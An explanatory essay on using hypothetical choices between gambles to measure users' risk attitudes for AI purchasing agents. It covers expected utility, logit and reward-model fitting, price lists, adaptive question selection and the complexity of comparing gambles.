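# Hypothetical choice experiments as preference data for AI systems: complexity, cognitive overload and bias

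## What is a hypothetical choice experiment, and why would an AI system need one?

A hypothetical choice experiment is a series of questions in which a person picks between options, knowing that nobody will carry out the choice. Economists use these experiments to study preferences, partly because the questions can cover situations that never arise in ordinary life. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), a work on welfare economics, describes this as their great advantage over records of what people did. When the subject is risk, the options are usually gambles (many papers write "lotteries"), which are sets of possible outcomes with a stated probability for each. AI developers have reason to be interested in these experiments because software agents now make purchases for people, and many purchases involve some risk.

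Booking.com's AI agent Lola can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants, according to *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026). Suppose such an agent has found two itineraries, with travel times and probabilities taken from *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024). The first has a long layover and little danger of a missed connection, with a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and a 60% chance of taking 16. The second has a short layover, with a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and a 60% chance of taking 20. Both take 15.2 hours on average, so the agent can't use average travel time to choose between them, but the traveller may still strongly prefer one.

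The traveller's instructions may not settle which flight the agent should choose either. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine someone who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the request didn't rule out. One safeguard is to make the user approve each purchase. In November 2026, four companies demonstrated a live purchase in which an agent handled everything from search to ticketing, but the user approved the flight and price before the agent bought the ticket, according to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026). This lets the user catch a wrong price, but not review the itineraries the agent has already discarded.

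### Gambles, utility and risk attitude

Knowing what a person wants and believes is not enough to predict a risky choice. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate this with two diners, Nate and Kate. Both like a new restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and both put their chance of getting a table at the new one at 50%. Nate tries the new restaurant, while Kate reserves a table at the mediocre one. They differ in their risk attitude, which is how much expected gain a person will give up to avoid uncertainty, or demand to take it on.

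The expected value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A coin flip that pays $100 on heads and $25 on tails has an expected value of $62.50. Gambles with the same expected value can have very different outcomes. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5, but few people would treat them alike.

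Expected utility theory replaces each outcome with its utility, a number for how much the person values it, and averages those numbers instead:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

If utility rises more slowly than money, the person is averse to risk over money. With a square-root utility function, the $100 prize has a utility of 10 and the $25 prize has a utility of 5, so the coin flip has an expected utility of 7.5. A sure payment of $56.25 has the same utility, since 7.5 squared is 56.25. This is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the person finds as good as the gamble. The person would give up $6.25 of expected value to avoid the uncertainty.

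Researchers often use a family of utility functions in which a single number, γ, sets the degree of risk aversion. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, write the function as u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), with the logarithm of x when γ equals 1. For the same coin flip, the certainty equivalent is $62.50 at γ = 0 (indifference to risk), $56.25 at γ = 0.5, $50 at γ = 1 and $40 at γ = 2. As γ increases, the certainty equivalent approaches $25, the worst outcome. A negative γ describes someone who likes risk, and at γ = −1 the certainty equivalent is about $73.

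Some philosophers prefer to keep risk attitude out of the utility function. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which Clatterbuck and colleagues set out, a cautious person discounts the chance of doing better than the worst case. Consider a coin flip that wins 200 or loses 100. The worst case is −100, and there is a 0.5 chance of getting 300 more, so the bet is worth −100 + 0.5 × 300 = 50. A cautious person who squares that probability values the bet at −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25 and declines it. Clatterbuck and colleagues favour separating risk attitude from utility because this distinguishes Kate, who likes the new restaurant but not the risk, from someone who simply dislikes the food there. It might not be possible to distinguish the two from their choices alone.

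### The logit choice rule and how to fit it

People do not always answer the same question the same way twice. A model of their answers therefore needs room for choice noise, meaning variation that does not come from what the person prefers. The usual device is the logit choice rule, which turns the difference in utility between two options into a probability:

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−η[U(A) − U(B)]))

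Here U(A) and U(B) are the expected utilities of the options, and η is what Enke and Shubatt (2023) call the responsiveness or precision parameter in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*. When η is 0, the person picks at random. As η grows, the person picks the better option more reliably. Suppose the square-root person from above must choose between the coin flip (utility 7.5) and a sure $50 (utility about 7.07). The coin flip is better by about 0.43, and the person takes it 52% of the time with η = 0.2, about 70% with η = 2, and about 99% with η = 10. At any given η, people choose less consistently when the two utilities are close than when they are far apart.

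To fit the rule, a researcher works backwards from a person's answers to the parameters. Say the person meets that same question ten times and takes the coin flip seven times. A square-root utility with η = 2 fits well, but so does no aversion to risk at all (γ = 0) with a much lower precision, about 0.07 on the dollar scale. Repeating the question cannot show whether the person is cautious or careless, but changing the sure amount can help. If it rises to $60, the square-root person should take the coin flip 38% of the time and the careless risk-neutral person 54%, so elicitation needs a spread of questions. The researcher then chooses the pair of γ and η that makes the whole set of answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Ellis and Huang fit such a model to each person's 13 choices, and *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026), a study of the rules behind risky choice, fits the same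 kind of model as one of its benchmarks.

The rule has known defects. Utility has no natural unit, so doubling every utility and halving η leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore cannot compare values of η across people whose utility functions differ. Fitting one noise level for everyone ignores this problem. When Keffert and Schweizer refitted data from an earlier experiment this way, the estimates of risk aversion fell in a narrow range. The estimates spread out and mostly agreed with those from other models when each person had a separate noise level.

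A subtler defect is that greater aversion to risk does not always make the safer choice more likely. Suppose the $100-or-$25 coin flip is compared with a variant in which heads leads to a second flip for $150 or $50. A moderately cautious person prefers the original. An extremely cautious person considers almost nothing but the worst outcome, which is $25 in both, and so is nearly as indifferent as a risk-neutral person. A near fifty-fifty split in someone's choices could therefore indicate either extreme caution or risk neutrality. Economists have criticised the choice rule for this, but Keffert and Schweizer attribute much of the problem to the pair of gambles, which they consider a poor question for measuring risk aversion. That seems right, and it means that whoever writes the questions has to choose gambles that measure risk aversion well.

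### From choice rule to preference model

AI developers use nearly the same equation. They train a preference model, or reward model, on people's comparisons to predict which option people will prefer. The model assigns each option a score r, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is 1/(1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])). Machine-learning papers call this the Bradley–Terry model, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that it is the economists' binary logit. The developer again uses maximum likelihood, adjusting the model's parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer then trains the AI system to produce outputs that score highly.

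An economist's utility function has one or two meaningful parameters, such as γ, whereas in machine learning the score usually comes from a neural network whose parameters have no such meaning. The scale of the scores also includes the effect of η, so a wide gap between two scores may come from a strong preference or merely from consistent answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, explains that comparisons identify only differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, therefore recommends testing a reward model on comparisons not used to train it and warns against reading its score as an absolute utility.

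Most reward models pool the judgements of many people. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the result depends on whom the developer sampled and how the fitting weights them, so it is not a neutral "human preference". An agent that learns from a single user avoids the pooling but has only one person's answers to learn from.

### Calibrating an agent to its user

Whether an agent should copy its user's risk attitude is a separate question. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish agents that represent the user, such as personal assistants, from off-the-shelf tools whose risk attitude the developer sets or tightly limits. An agent that represents the user needs a measurement of that person's risk attitude, but for a tool it may be enough to know which of a few settings suits the user.

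For an agent that does defer to its user, they divide calibration into three steps:

1. Elicit the user's behaviour or judgements about actions under uncertainty.
2. Fit or build a model of the risk attitudes that produced them.
3. Use the model to design actions that the user will approve of.

The flight agent might show the traveller pairs of itineraries to choose between, estimate how many hours of expected travel time the traveller would trade for certainty, and then rank real flights accordingly. A mistake in the first step affects the final choice of tickets. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore choose between learning methods largely by the quality of the data each one uses, and match three methods with three kinds of data. The last column shows their scheme applied to flights.

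| Learning method | What it learns from | Data about risk | For a flight agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Observed behaviour | Actual choices | The traveller's past bookings |
| Prompting | Instructions in ordinary language | Self-report | "I would rather wait than miss a connection" |
| Preference modelling | Ratings or comparisons of options | Choices between gambles | Answers to pairs of imaginary itineraries |

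The pairing is less strict than a table makes it look. Clatterbuck and colleagues say that the methods have no sharp boundaries and that advanced agents will probably combine them. Ellis and Huang departed from the pairing by giving each person's choices between gambles directly to a language model as information about that person, without training a reward model. An objection to data from gambles is therefore separate from an objection to preference modelling, though people often raise both together.

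Clatterbuck and colleagues call fitting a model to people's hypothetical choices among gambles "a flawed approach". They argue that the resulting risk parameters depend too much on the size of the stakes, the level of the probabilities and the context, so a model trained on them will overfit, learning incidental features of the questions along with the preference. They add that the questions are complex, can overload people and invite systematic bias. They consider actual behaviour more valid evidence than hypothetical choices. They also consider people's general descriptions of their own willingness to take risks more reliable, though coarser, than their choices between gambles.

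Their verdict rests on a review of other people's experiments and combines two objections, that the choices are imaginary and that they are choices between gambles. These need separate tests because real payment would fix only the first. The kind of error in the data also matters. The logit rule can handle answers that vary randomly around a stable preference, provided there are enough of them and the variation is equally wide on every question. It can't correct answers that all err in the same direction. If travellers take more risks on a questionnaire than at the airport, asking a thousand more questions will make the developer's estimate more precise without removing the bias.

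### What "stated" and "revealed" preferences mean

Much of the evidence is labelled "stated preference" or "revealed preference", but authors define these terms differently. For Clatterbuck and colleagues, stated preferences are whatever the user reports, in answer to test questions or in a prompt, and revealed preferences are those that best explain the user's actual behaviour. By this definition, an unpaid choice between gambles is a stated preference. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025), an econometrics paper, likewise uses "stated" for choices in hypothetical scenarios. Ellis and Huang use "stated" for the written instructions that people gave to an AI agent, and "revealed" for choices between gambles that the same people had made beforehand. Nobody played those gambles for money. The choices affected a person's pay only because an agent used them to choose among new gambles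 for that person, and one of the new gambles could be played for a bonus.

Psychologists who study risk distinguish revealed from stated preferences in yet another way. In *How people know their risk preference*, Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020) count laboratory gambles and observed behaviour, such as saving, as revealed preferences. They count people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks, and their answers to hypothetical scenarios, as stated preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies both terms to language models, comparing the principles a model states with the options it picks in concrete scenarios.

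The labels "stated" and "revealed" can make compatible findings look contradictory. Ellis and Huang report that revealed preferences guided an AI agent better than stated ones, while Arslan and colleagues, summarizing earlier comparisons, report that stated preferences did better. In both cases, "revealed" covers choices between gambles. But the "stated" data were free-text instructions in Ellis and Huang's study and mainly self-ratings in the earlier comparisons. The measures of success also differed, since Ellis and Huang scored their agents on further gambles, whereas the earlier comparisons used stability over time and the risks people take in real life.

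## What exactly are users asked, and what do their answers reveal?

The best-known set of questions about gambles comes from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002). It is a multiple price list, a table of paired gambles, one safer and one riskier, in which the riskier improves row by row. It was the most cited method of measuring risk attitudes when *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods* (Crosetto and Filippin, 2013) compared it with other methods. A developer could give users such a list or a shorter task, such as comparing a single pair of gambles, picking a favourite from an ordered set, dividing a sum between a safe and a risky asset, or naming a certainty equivalent.

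### The Holt and Laury list

The participant sees ten rows and chooses option A or option B in each. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. Within a row, both options have the same chance of paying their higher amount, and that chance rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. Holt and Laury explained the chances as throws of a ten-sided die. Participants did not see the expected values or the last column below. That column gives the degree of risk aversion (γ) that Holt and Laury infer for a person who last chooses A in that row.

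| Row | Chance of higher amount | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | γ if this is the last A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | below −0.95 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | −0.95 to −0.49 |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | −0.49 to −0.15 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | 0.15 to 0.41 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 0.41 to 0.68 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 0.68 to 0.97 |
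| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | 0.97 to 1.37 |
| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | above 1.37 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | (B is better for everyone) |

In row 1, the expected value is 0.1 × $2.00 + 0.9 × $1.60 = $1.64 for option A and 0.1 × $3.85 + 0.9 × $0.10 ≈ $0.48 for option B. Only someone who loves risk would take B. Option A's expected value is still 16 cents higher in row 4, but B's is about 18 cents higher in row 5, so a risk-neutral person chooses A four times and then switches. Row 10 involves no risk, and anyone who picks A there has probably misread the table.

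A person who still chooses A after row 4 gives up expected value for safety. Choosing A costs an average of 51 cents in row 6 and 85 cents in row 7, so someone who switches to B after row 6 accepts the first loss but not the second. This interpretation needs no theory of utility, but it applies only to these prizes.

### From a switch to a range of γ

To compare people across lists with different prizes, researchers usually assume constant relative risk aversion, which means that multiplying every prize by the same number doesn't change anyone's choice. Relative risk aversion, −x·u″(x)/u′(x), measures how sharply the utility function u curves at an amount x, in proportion to x. If u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), then u′(x) = x^(−γ) and u″(x) = −γx^(−γ−1), so relative risk aversion equals γ at every amount. The assumption is only an approximation, since Holt and Laury's participants became more cautious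 when the prizes were both real and much larger.

Suppose a person switches after row 6. Let p be the chance of the higher amount and write s for 1 − γ. The person is indifferent between the two options when

p·2.00^s + (1 − p)·1.60^s = p·3.85^s + (1 − p)·0.10^s

The divisor in the utility function is the same on both sides and cancels. Solving for p gives the chance at which the person should switch:

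p* = (1.60^s − 0.10^s) / [(1.60^s − 0.10^s) + (3.85^s − 2.00^s)]

For a risk-neutral person (γ = 0), p* is 1.50/3.35, or about 45%, which falls between rows 4 and 5. For someone with square-root utility (γ = 0.5), it is about 63%, between rows 6 and 7. A person who takes A at 60% and B at 70% must have a p* between those two values. p* is 60% when γ is about 0.41 and 70% when γ is about 0.68, which are the limits in the table.

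A list with more rows can place this person more exactly. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, used a 20-row list with steps of five percentage points, and its ranges near the middle are about half as wide as this list's.

A narrower range doesn't help if the utility function is the wrong explanation for the switch. The cautious person in Buchak's theory values money at face value but squares the chance of doing better than the worst case. In row 6, this person treats 60% as 36%, values A at $1.74 and B at $1.45, and takes A. In row 7, the 70% becomes 49%, and B wins by $1.94 to $1.80. The square-root person gives the same ten answers, but their dislike of risk comes from how they value money, not from how they treat probabilities.

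Drichoutis and Lusk (2012) make this complaint about multiple price lists in general. They argue that Holt and Laury's list is probably better at measuring how people weight probabilities than at measuring the curvature of their utility, which is what γ is supposed to describe. A question with fixed odds can tell the two people apart. Given a choice between a sure $50 and a coin flip that pays $100 or $25, the square-root person takes the flip, which is worth $56.25 to them. The person who squares probabilities values the flip at $43.75 and takes the $50. *Measuring Risk Aversion Model Independently* reports an experiment that compared Holt and Laury's list with a method that keeps every chance at 50%. Both methods sorted people the same way into those who were averse to risk and those who liked it, but they ranked people quite differently by how averse they were. A developer who needs only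 a cautious and a bold setting might accept the difference in rankings, but one who wants to price a nonrefundable ticket for a particular user probably shouldn't.

### When a user switches back

Some people choose B and then return to A further down, as 28 of Holt and Laury's 212 participants did on their first list. Suppose a user chooses A in rows 1 to 4, B in row 5, A in row 6 and B from row 7 on. No single γ fits these answers, because choosing B in row 5 requires a γ below 0.15 and choosing A in row 6 requires one above 0.41.

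Holt and Laury deal with such cases by counting the safe choices. This user made five, which puts γ between 0.15 and 0.41. A consistent person in that range would have made the opposite choice in both row 5 and row 6, but the count is still a reasonable compromise, because someone in the middle of the range would find the two options in each of those rows almost equally attractive. Fitting the logit choice rule to the ten answers also puts γ at roughly 0.3, with a precision η of about 4.

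The count of safe choices becomes misleading when the answers are more scattered. Someone who alternates between A and B on every row also makes five safe choices, so they get the same γ as someone who switched once after row 5. Holt and Laury could rely on the count because most of their inconsistent participants still had a clear dividing point, with a few stray answers around it. A developer should check for that pattern before using the count.

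Software can also prevent the problem by making users choose a single switching point, as Zhou and Hey (2017) did in *Context matters*. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention a slider that does the same. The data are more consistent, but the developer no longer finds out which users were confused. A list with only one switching point also gives no usable estimate of choice noise, because the answers perfectly fit a person who chooses without noise, so the estimate of η has no upper limit.

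### A row as a travel choice

The two itineraries from Clatterbuck and colleagues fit the same structure. In row 6, the traveller would choose between a long layover, with a 60% chance of 14 hours and a 40% chance of 16, and a short one, with a 60% chance of 8 hours and a 40% chance of 20. The averages are 14.8 and 12.8 hours, compared with 14.6 and 11.6 in row 7.

A traveller who takes the long layover in row 6 and the short one in row 7 will give up two hours on average to avoid the risk of a 20-hour trip, but not three. The agent can apply that directly to flights of similar length. Turning it into a γ would be harder, because relative risk aversion describes amounts gained from a starting point of zero. Travellers want fewer hours of travel, not more, so γ would depend on which journey time the developer treated as zero.

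### Single pairs

Almost anyone can understand a question about two gambles, while a list takes time to explain. In one of Zhou and Hey's pairs, the first gamble offered an 80% chance of £10 and a 20% chance of £5, and the second offered a 40% chance of £15 and a 60% chance of £5. Both have an expected value of £9, but the second replaces the first's £10 prize with an even chance of £5 or £15, so anyone averse to risk should prefer the first.

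That answer shows whether a person's γ is above or below zero, but not how cautious a cautious person is. Zhou and Hey point out that a pair shows which gamble someone prefers but not by how much. Other pairs show whether γ is above or below other values, and the developer needs enough of them to narrow the range.

In a price list, only the chance of the higher amount changes, so the developer can see where the user switches from one option to the other. Separate pairs have no such switching point, because they usually differ in both prizes and probabilities and are shown in random order. Some answers will also contradict each other, so the developer has to fit a utility function and a noise level to the whole set, as with the logit rule. Zhou and Hey asked each participant to judge 80 pairs.

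### One gamble from an ordered set

The user may instead see several gambles at once, ordered from safest to riskiest, and pick a favourite. Crosetto and Filippin used five coin flips, which paid €4 either way, €6 or €3, €8 or €2, €10 or €1, and €12 or €0. The expected value rises from €4 to €6 as the gap between the outcomes widens.

Caferra and colleagues give the range of γ for each choice in a set where every amount is four times as large. Under constant relative risk aversion, the same ranges apply here. Someone who picks the certain €4 has a γ above 2. The next three choices imply a γ of 0.67 to 2, 0.38 to 0.67, and 0.20 to 0.38. The square-root person chooses the gamble that pays €8 or €2, so this single answer narrows down their γ about as precisely as Holt and Laury's ten answers do.

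The set is much worse at telling bolder people apart. Anyone with a γ below 0.20 picks the last gamble, whether they are slightly cautious, indifferent to risk or fond of it. A sixth gamble can help. In another set that Caferra and colleagues used, the sixth gamble is riskier than the fifth and has a lower expected value, so only someone who likes risk should choose it.

This format is familiar from retirement plans that offer a conservative, a moderate and an aggressive portfolio, and from travel sites that show a few recommended flights. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an agent could choose its early suggestions to learn as much as possible about the user's risk attitude. The user would then see some flights because they were informative rather than good, which seems a real drawback if the user is trying to book a trip.

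### Dividing a sum

In the investment task that Crosetto and Filippin used, a person receives €4 and decides how much to put into a risky asset. The asset has a 50% chance of paying two and a half times the amount invested, and otherwise pays nothing. If the person invests k, they finish with 4 + 1.5k or 4 − k. Each euro invested adds 25 cents to the expected value, so a risk-neutral person invests everything.

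A cautious person invests until the possible gain from another cent no longer makes up for the possible loss. With constant relative risk aversion, this happens when

(4 + 1.5k)/(4 − k) = 1.5^(1/γ)

Someone with γ = 0.5 invests €1.33, and someone with γ = 1 invests €0.67. An investment of €2.50 implies a γ of about 0.25. For risk-averse people, one answer therefore gives a single value of γ instead of a range. But people who like risk and people who are neutral to it both invest the full €4.

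The terms of the investment affect how well answers distinguish levels of risk aversion. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote a survey question in which respondents imagine winning €100,000 and decide how much to invest in an asset that is equally likely to double or halve in value. These terms are generous enough that everyone with a γ of 0.5 or less should invest the whole sum. Someone with square-root utility (γ = 0.5), who would invest only a third of the money in the €4 task, therefore gives the same answer as someone who doesn't mind risk at all.

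### Naming a certainty equivalent

The developer can also ask for the certainty equivalent directly and calculate γ from the answer. For the coin flip between $100 and $25, an answer of $56.25 implies a γ of 0.5. A travel agent could ask what guaranteed journey time would be as good as a 40% chance of 8 hours and a 60% chance of 20. A traveller who says 17 hours would accept a journey 1.8 hours longer than the average of 15.2 hours in exchange for certainty.

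When researchers pay for this answer, they often use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. In Zhou and Hey's version, the participant names an amount and the computer draws another at random from between the gamble's two prizes. If the computer's amount is higher, the participant receives it. Otherwise, the participant plays the gamble. If the square-root person names $70 and the computer draws $60, they must play a gamble worth $56.25 to them instead of receiving $60. If they name $50 and the computer draws $53, they receive $53 instead of playing the gamble, which is worth more to them. They therefore do best by naming $56.25, the gamble's true value to them.

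Many people find the mechanism hard to follow. A hypothetical question can leave out the mechanism, but then the user has no financial reason to be exact, and small errors can change the estimate a lot. For example, if someone whose certainty equivalent is $55 rounds it to $50, their estimated γ rises from 0.6 to 1.

### Information against effort

The table below compares what a developer would learn in each format about a user with γ = 0.5 who makes no mistakes.

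| Format | What the user does | Choices | What the developer can infer about γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple price list (Holt and Laury) | Takes A in rows 1–6, then B | 10 | 0.41 to 0.68 |
| Single pair (Zhou and Hey's £9 gambles) | Takes the safer gamble | 1 | Above 0 |
| Ordered set (five coin flips) | Takes €8 or €2 | 1 | 0.38 to 0.67 |
| Dividing a sum (€4) | Invests €1.33 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Certainty equivalent ($100 or $25) | Names $56.25 | 1 | 0.5 |

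The last two formats' apparent advantage in precision depends on the user being able to find the exact amount. Zhou and Hey expect such answers to be more informative but also to require more thought. The number of choices is a poor guide to effort. Crosetto and Filippin's participants each tried one format and rated its difficulty from 1 to 10. The ten-row list averaged 3.3, the investment task 3.2 and the ordered set 2.9, and the differences were not statistically significant. Most participants were university students, though, and users in general might find the list harder.

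Caferra and colleagues defend the list because it makes people confirm their attitude several times. Going to a casino once, they argue, doesn't show that someone always likes risk. This argument holds only if people consider each row afresh. Crosetto and Filippin analysed the ten rows as ten choices, whereas Zhou and Hey counted a whole list as one, because they think people pick a switching point and then fill in the rest. Holt and Laury noticed that participants often began with the easy rows at the top and bottom and crossed out answers near the switch, which suggests that they were working out where to switch, as Zhou and Hey think. If Zhou and Hey are right, a developer who treats one list as ten separate observations will be too confident in the result.

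A developer also cannot separate preference from choice noise using only one answer, whatever the question format. Zhou and Hey criticise earlier comparisons of formats for often relying on one task per person. They gave each of their 96 participants 48 price lists, 80 pairs, 54 certainty equivalents and 81 divisions of a sum. Few people would answer that many questions before letting an agent book a flight.

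### Letting an algorithm choose the next question

Many questions in a long fixed sequence are wasted. Once someone has turned down several good gambles, offering a worse one adds little information. An adaptive method uses the answers so far to choose the next question.

Suppose the developer thinks a user has a γ of 0, 0.5, 1 or 2, and considers each equally likely. People with these values have certainty equivalents of $62.50, $56.25, $50 and $40 for the coin flip. Offering a sure $30 instead of the flip would be useless, because all four would take the flip. If the offer is $53, the first two would take the flip and the last two would take the money. A second offer, of $59 to a user who took the flip or $45 to one who took the money, separates the remaining pair. Two questions are therefore enough to identify which of the four values the user has, if the user makes no mistakes.

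To give an algorithm a score for how useful a question is, Daviet (2019), in *Sequential Optimal Inference (SOI)*, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far an answer moves the developer's beliefs. If p is the probability of a given γ before the answer and q its probability afterwards, the divergence is the sum of q·log₂(q/p) over all the values of γ. The $30 question scores 0. With perfect answers, the $53 question raises two of the probabilities from 25% to 50% and reduces the others to zero, which scores 1 bit. If users give the wrong answer 10% of the time, the probabilities become 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%, and the score falls to 0.53 bits, so the developer needs more questions to learn as much.

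For each candidate question, the algorithm calculates this score for every possible answer and averages the scores, weighting each by how likely that answer is. It then asks the user the question with the highest average, updates the probabilities and repeats the process. The initial probabilities can come from other people's answers, and Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest using data on the general population in a similar way.

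*Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* reports that, in simulations, this approach produced estimates about twice as accurate as those from established methods. In a paid survey of 2,000 people representative of the US population, its estimates of risk attitude were also more accurate and more stable over time, and the questions were quicker to answer. The method also works with questions other than pairs. Imai and Camerer (2016) used it to choose questions in which people divided money between earlier and later payments, and it beat fixed sequences of questions in online experiments.

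Simulated users follow the model the researcher gave them, but real users may not. Suppose the person who squares probabilities answers the adaptive questions above. The coin flip is worth $43.75 to them, so they take the $53 and then the $45, and the algorithm infers that γ is 2. On Holt and Laury's list, the same person's answers would match a γ of 0.5. More coin-flip questions would not expose the mistake, because the odds are always the same. The developer would need questions with different probabilities and a model that allows for both kinds of caution.

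## Why are gambles hard to compare, and what does the difficulty do to the data?

The logit rule usually gives each person a single precision, η, for every question, even though some gambles are harder to compare than others. Enke and Shubatt illustrate this with two choices. One was between a sure $25 and a gamble with a 99% chance of $18 and a 1% chance of $33. The other was between a sure $26 and a gamble with a 75% chance of $8 and a 25% chance of $52. The sure payment exceeds the gamble's expected value by about $7 in both choices, but 9% of people took the first gamble and 42% took the second.

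Some of them may simply have liked the chance of winning $52. To show that the second choice is harder, Enke and Shubatt needed a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on people's tastes.

### Measuring difficulty by error rates

Enke and Shubatt use "complexity" to mean how hard it is to work out which option one prefers. Researchers can't observe this directly, because they don't know which option the person really prefers. Enke and Shubatt therefore set a task with a right answer. They showed 1,148 people sets of gambles, nearly always pairs, and asked which gamble would pay more on average if a computer ran it many times. A correct answer could earn a fixed $10 bonus and nobody played the gambles, so people's attitudes to risk should not have affected their answers.

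The task covered 2,220 problems. On the average problem, 27% of people picked the wrong gamble, though they put their own chance of error at 18%. Enke and Shubatt then searched 46 features of the problems for the best predictors of the error rate and combined a handful into an index. An index of 0.24 means that they expect 24% of people to pick the wrong gamble. The index is higher when the payouts are large, when there are many possible outcomes, when a gamble involves losses or an uncertain probability, and when the two gambles' expected values are close. The most important feature by far is what they call excess dissimilarity.

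Using this index for ordinary choices assumes that whatever makes it hard to find the higher average also makes it hard to find the gamble one prefers. The same problems must be harder in both tasks, but the tasks need not be equally hard. Enke and Shubatt tested this by asking another 250 people to choose the gambles they preferred and say how sure they were. People were less sure on problems with a higher index (a correlation of 0.49).

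*Complex for Whom?* (Agranov, Schotter and Trevino, 2025) provides an independent check on the index. It counted a choice as easy for someone who was faster and more confident than on their average task. By this standard, 63% of people found a pair with an index of 0.17 easy, compared with 39% for a pair with an index of 0.27. The study also turned both pairs into arithmetic problems by replacing the gambles with boxes of money whose average the person would receive for certain. The shares who found these versions easy were 42% and 25%. The index ranked the two pairs correctly, but it probably overstates how often people choose the wrong gamble for themselves, because the arithmetic was harder than the choice.

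### Excess dissimilarity

Two gambles are hard to compare when each has large advantages over the other. To measure this, Enke and Shubatt line up the outcomes of both gambles from worst to best and compare them at each point. They add up all the gaps, whichever gamble is ahead, and subtract the difference in expected value:

excess dissimilarity = ∫ |F_A(x) − F_B(x)| dx − |EV(A) − EV(B)|

Here F_A(x) is the probability that gamble A pays x or less, and the integral is the area between the two gambles' curves. In one of their examples, A has an 80% chance of paying $20, B has a 70% chance of paying $21, and each pays nothing otherwise.

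| Outcomes, from worst to best | A pays | B pays | Gap × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Next 10% | $20 | $0 | $2.00 in A's favour |
| Top 70% | $20 | $21 | $0.70 in B's favour |

The gaps add up to $2.70, and the expected values, $16.00 and $14.70, differ by $1.30, so the excess dissimilarity is $1.40. If B is instead a 21% chance of $70, its expected value stays the same, but the gaps grow. A pays $20 more in 59% of outcomes, which contributes $11.80, and the new gamble pays $50 more in the top 21%, which contributes $10.50. These gaps add up to $22.30, so the excess dissimilarity is $21.00. With Enke and Shubatt's published weights, the predicted error rate rises from about 24% to about 37%, mostly because of the greater dissimilarity and partly because the prize is larger.

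The measure equals twice the smaller of the two totals, one in favour of each gamble, so it is zero when one option is at least as good at every point. A traveller can easily choose between two itineraries if one is three hours shorter in both the good case and the bad case. The two itineraries with the same 15.2-hour average are harder to compare, because one is six hours shorter in the good case but four hours longer in the bad one.

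Holt and Laury's price list has the same problem. Excess dissimilarity is 37 cents in the first row, rises to $1.50 in the fifth and falls to zero in the last. The hardest rows are near the point where a risk-neutral person switches, and for many people, the answers in those rows determine their estimated risk attitude.

### The test on a million choices

Enke and Shubatt applied the index to about a million decisions in almost 11,000 problems, most of them from a dataset that Peterson and colleagues collected for another purpose. People in that dataset answered each problem five times in a row. Enke and Shubatt counted a person as inconsistent on a problem if their five answers were not all the same.

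The share of people who changed their answer when a problem was immediately repeated had a correlation of 0.56 with the problem's complexity index. That share was 35 percentage points higher at very high complexity than at very low complexity. People also picked the gamble with the lower expected value more often, by 39 points. Picking it is not always a mistake, since a cautious person may have good reason to give up some expected value. Inconsistency is better evidence of noise, because someone with a clear preference has no obvious reason to change their answer moments later. The inconsistency figures may understate how unsure people were, since they could have copied their previous answer.

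Enke and Shubatt found that complexity explains inconsistent answers better than near-indifference, the usual explanation. They estimated how much people valued each gamble using prospect theory, a model that allows for distorted probabilities and a special dislike of losses. The estimated gap in value between the two gambles explained 3% of the variation in inconsistency across problems, while the complexity index explained 30%, so a developer who attributes inconsistent answers to near-indifference will often be wrong.

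The paper is still a 2023 working paper, but one of its authors has since extended the idea. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024, revised October 2026) applies it to phone plans and delayed payments as well as gambles. Across the three kinds of choice, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on a repeated problem when the trade-offs were most complex than when they were simplest.

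An example from Shubatt and Yang shows that a sure payment doesn't always make a question easier. They consider a gamble with a 20% chance of $20 and an 80% chance of $3.20 simple to compare with a 25% chance of $27 and a 75% chance of $3, but harder to compare with a sure $9. Both alternatives have an expected value of $9. The risky alternative pays only 20 cents less than the original gamble over the lowest 75% of outcomes and at least $7 more over the top 25%, so the excess dissimilarity is only 30 cents. The sure $9 is much better than the original gamble in the bad case and much worse in the good one, so the excess dissimilarity is $4.40.

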